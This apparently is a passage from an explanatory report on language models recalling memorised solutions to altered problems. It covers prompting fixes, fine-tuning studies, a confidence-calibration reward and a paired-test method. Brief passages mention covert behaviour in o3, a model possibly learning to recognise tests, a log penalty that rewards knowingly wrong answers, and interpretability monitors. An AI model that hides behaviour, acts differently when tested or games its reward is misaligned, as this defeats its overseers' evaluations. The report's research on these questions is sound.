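Li and colleagues ran their paired test on four models with three instructions of this kind: to think step by step, to list the conditions that the goal requires, or to break the goal into steps and resources. Only one of the twelve combinations of model and instruction reliably raised selectivity, the measure of whether a model's choice follows the requirement. Breaking down the goal, which is close to Jo's "task" step, raised DeepSeek R1's score by 0.04, from 0.84. Six of the twelve estimated effects were negative.

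A fourth instruction, to imagine that the most prominent resource or place in the question was unavailable, made DeepSeek R1 much worse in a way that an ordinary test would have missed. When a requirement applied, the model chose correctly about as often as before. When none applied, the rate at which it acted as if one did rose by 31 percentage points, and its selectivity fell to about 0.53.

On the researchers' earlier, less controlled set of 500 questions, the instruction to list conditions raised the share that Llama 4 Scout got right in all ten attempts from 51 to 58 per cent. The whole gain came from questions in which the requirement no longer applied, where the share rose from 28 to 58 per cent. On questions with an active requirement, which the instruction was meant to help with, the share fell from 67 to 57 per cent.

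The paired test may be somewhat unfair to these prompts. Its standard format puts the choice on the first line, before any visible steps, and Jo blames that order for the failures in InterviewMate. But the order can't explain the poor results for a model that thinks privately before writing its first line.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues tried to forbid recall with a prompt that tells the model to read the puzzle twice, use no memorised solutions, assume no "standard" interpretation and check its answer against the question. On the 149 puzzle variants, the prompt raised the scores of five open models by between 4.7 percentage points (Llama) and 10.1 (InternLM), or between 7 and 15 more puzzles solved. Qwen, the best of the five, improved from 49.7 to 56.4 per cent, so it still missed more than two-fifths of the puzzles.

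The researchers refined this prompt by studying failures on benchmark problems, so it may suit those problems better than new ones. It can't stop a model from recalling a solution if the model doesn't recognize that it is doing so. Such instructions can also harm performance on the originals, as happened in the illusion study when Sun and colleagues told GPT-5 to ignore prior knowledge.

### Training on changed problems

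If models fail because changed versions of familiar problems are rare in their training data, the obvious remedy is to add more of these problems. *The Riddle Riddle* leaves open whether this would reduce the error and whether any improvement would extend beyond riddles.

A fair test of whether a model has learned to reason instead of recall would train it on altered riddles, then test it on the original and altered versions of a different kind of problem, such as the textbook calculations. Testing it on more altered riddles would not be enough, because it might have learned only that riddles with an odd detail have plain answers, and that habit would fail on real riddles. The closest evidence comes from Schoen and colleagues, who found that training o3 to reason about principles made covert behaviour rarer in unfamiliar evaluations, but couldn't rule out that the model had partly learned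 to recognise tests.

How often training repeats its examples also matters. Sheikh (2026), in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further*, trained three copies of Qwen3.5-9B on the model's own correct solutions to mathematics problems. The first copy was trained on 579 solutions about eight times each, and the second on 4,480 solutions once each. The third was trained on the same 579 problems as the first, also about eight times each, but with a different solution each time.

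All three copies then solved about 95 per cent of a set of new problems. Sheikh trained them further on non-mathematical material. The mildest training was one pass through 8,544 everyday instructions and replies. Two stress tests used fewer examples but changed the weights faster. One used everyday instructions, and the other used puzzles paired with only their answers.

| Training solutions | Before further training | After everyday instructions | After the instruction stress test | After the bare-answer stress test |
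| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Few, repeated | 95.4% | 86.0% | 59.3% | 22.5% |
| Many, seen once | 94.6% | 94.8% | 94.7% | 94.8% |
| Few problems, new solutions each time | 94.6% | 95.0% | 94.9% | 94.2% |

After the stress test with everyday instructions, the copy with repeated solutions lost 9.6 points more than the copy that saw each solution once. The copy with new solutions lost nothing, so the harm came from repeating the solutions, not from having few problems. Mixing a small share of the original solutions (6.25 per cent) into the stress tests reduced the extra loss by 89 per cent with instructions and 46 per cent with bare answers.

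Only five further updates on worked solutions restored nearly all of the damaged copy's accuracy, so it had kept the ability to reason but was no longer using it well.

The size of the effect is uncertain. In repeats of the instruction stress test, the extra loss ranged from 12.6 to 61.1 points. The training adjusted only an *adapter*, a small set of weights added to the model. When Sheikh merged the adapter into the model and started a new one, the mild training did no harm, but the instruction stress test still did.

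None of this involved changed problems, so it doesn't show that the damaged copy was reciting old solutions. It does suggest that an experiment with changed problems should use a new solution at each repetition and test the model again after later training. All three of Sheikh's copies would have looked equally good in a test straight after the reasoning training.

### Rewards for honest confidence

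Training can also aim to make a model doubtful when it is likely to be wrong. In ordinary reinforcement learning on problems with known answers, a right answer earns one point and a wrong one earns nothing, however sure the model was. Damani and colleagues at MIT changed the reward in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025). Their model states its confidence along with its answer, and the reward is

*o* − (*c* − *o*)²

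Here *c* is the confidence and *o* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, as in the Brier score used for the medical questions. A wrong answer scores 0 − 0.9² = −0.81 at 90 per cent confidence and 0 − 0.5² = −0.25 at 50 per cent. A right answer scores 0.99 at 90 per cent and 0.75 at 50 per cent.

A model that is right half the time scores an average of (0.99 − 0.81) ÷ 2 = 0.09 points if it states 90 per cent confidence. If it states 50 per cent, it averages (0.75 − 0.25) ÷ 2 = 0.25, the highest score it can get. In general, a model with a probability *p* of being right does best by stating *p*. Its average score is then *p*², so it also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

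*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a logarithmic penalty, like the one used to train models to predict text, would let a model score better by giving an answer it knew to be wrong. A model that honestly stated 50 per cent confidence would score 0.5 − 0.693 = −0.193 on average, while a knowingly wrong answer given with zero confidence would score exactly zero. The squared penalty removes this incentive because the honest answer scores 0.25 on average.

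Ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse in these experiments. The new reward improved it substantially while keeping accuracy high, both on the kinds of questions used in training and on other kinds. It also did better than a separate program trained to estimate confidence afterwards.

Calibration might improve on average without reducing recall errors. In the earlier example, the model solves 90 per cent of the 990 original problems and half of the 10 changed ones. Lowering its confidence from 90 to 50 per cent gains it 0.16 points on a changed problem but loses it 0.16 points on an original. A model that correctly lowered its confidence on all 10 changed problems but also did so on 11 originals would therefore score worse than one that never lowered it. The reward would encourage doubt much more strongly if training included as many changed problems as originals, which is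 a good reason to combine the two remedies.

A model can state low confidence in an answer and still give it. In *AbstentionBench* (2025), which tests whether models decline to answer when they should, reasoning training made models less willing to decline. This is compatible with the finding that thinking models state better-calibrated confidence than others. Research on human problem-solving distinguishes monitoring (judging whether an answer is right) from control (acting on that judgment). Monitoring can improve while control gets worse, especially if training never rewards "I don't know".

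### Monitors that read internal activity

A monitor that reads a model's internal activity doesn't depend on what the model writes. Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) reports that Anthropic has found a complete account of a model's mechanisms difficult to produce, but is making better progress with tools that translate internal activity into text. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools in production, though the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

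Even a perfect detector of recalled answers would do a poor job of picking out the wrong ones, because most recalled answers are right. Suppose a model recalls correct answers to 800 of the 990 original problems and wrong answers to 5 of the 10 changed ones. The detector would flag all 805 answers, 800 of which are right.

A tool that produces text could be more useful if it named the problem the model was recalling, because a person or a program could then compare its details with those in the prompt. In Watanabe's study, summaries of the models' thinking already included the name of the illusion before the reply. Even with the name, someone still has to find the changed detail.

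### A test for users and evaluators

A paired test doesn't require access to a model's internal activity or its training. One of the atmospheric traps from Ran and colleagues shows how to build such a test.

1. Name the familiar problem. Here it is to find the speed of the wind circling a centre of low pressure. The wind would blow at *G* = 10 metres per second along a straight path. The other quantities are the radius of the circle, *R*, and the effect of the Earth's rotation, *f*, which give *fR* = 50 metres per second.
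2. Change one fact that decides the answer, and leave everything else alone. The trap replaces low pressure with high pressure.
3. Work out the right answer and the shortcut answer before asking the model. The formula for low pressure is ½*fR*(√(1 + 4*G*/*fR*) − 1), which gives 8.54 metres per second. The formula for high pressure is ½*fR*(1 − √(1 − 4*G*/*fR*)), which gives 13.82. The shortcut answer is therefore 8.54.
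4. Ask both versions many times, each time in a new conversation, so that earlier replies can't influence later ones.
5. Compare the answers to the two versions with the figures worked out beforehand.

In this trap, 9 of 27 attempts, from four of the nine configurations, gave exactly 8.54, which suggests that the models used the low-pressure formula. If a model answered 13.82 to both versions, it would have replaced one default with another.

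The number of attempts matters because some errors occur only occasionally. If a model makes the error a tenth of the time, an evaluator needs about 30 attempts to bring the chance of missing it below 5 per cent. The evaluator should also use several different pairs, since 30 attempts at one problem reveal little about how the model handles other problems.

A user with a practical question can often check whether the model is recalling an answer, even without knowing the right one, by reversing the fact that ought to decide the matter and asking again in a new conversation. For example, a hospital that asks about a child whose parents have agreed to a transfusion can ask again about parents who refuse. If the model recommends overriding the parents both times, it isn't taking their decision into account. A change in the advice is weaker evidence, because the model may respond to the right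 fact and still give bad advice. The method also fails if the user has overlooked the deciding fact, so in an important case it is worth listing the unusual details and reversing them one at a time.
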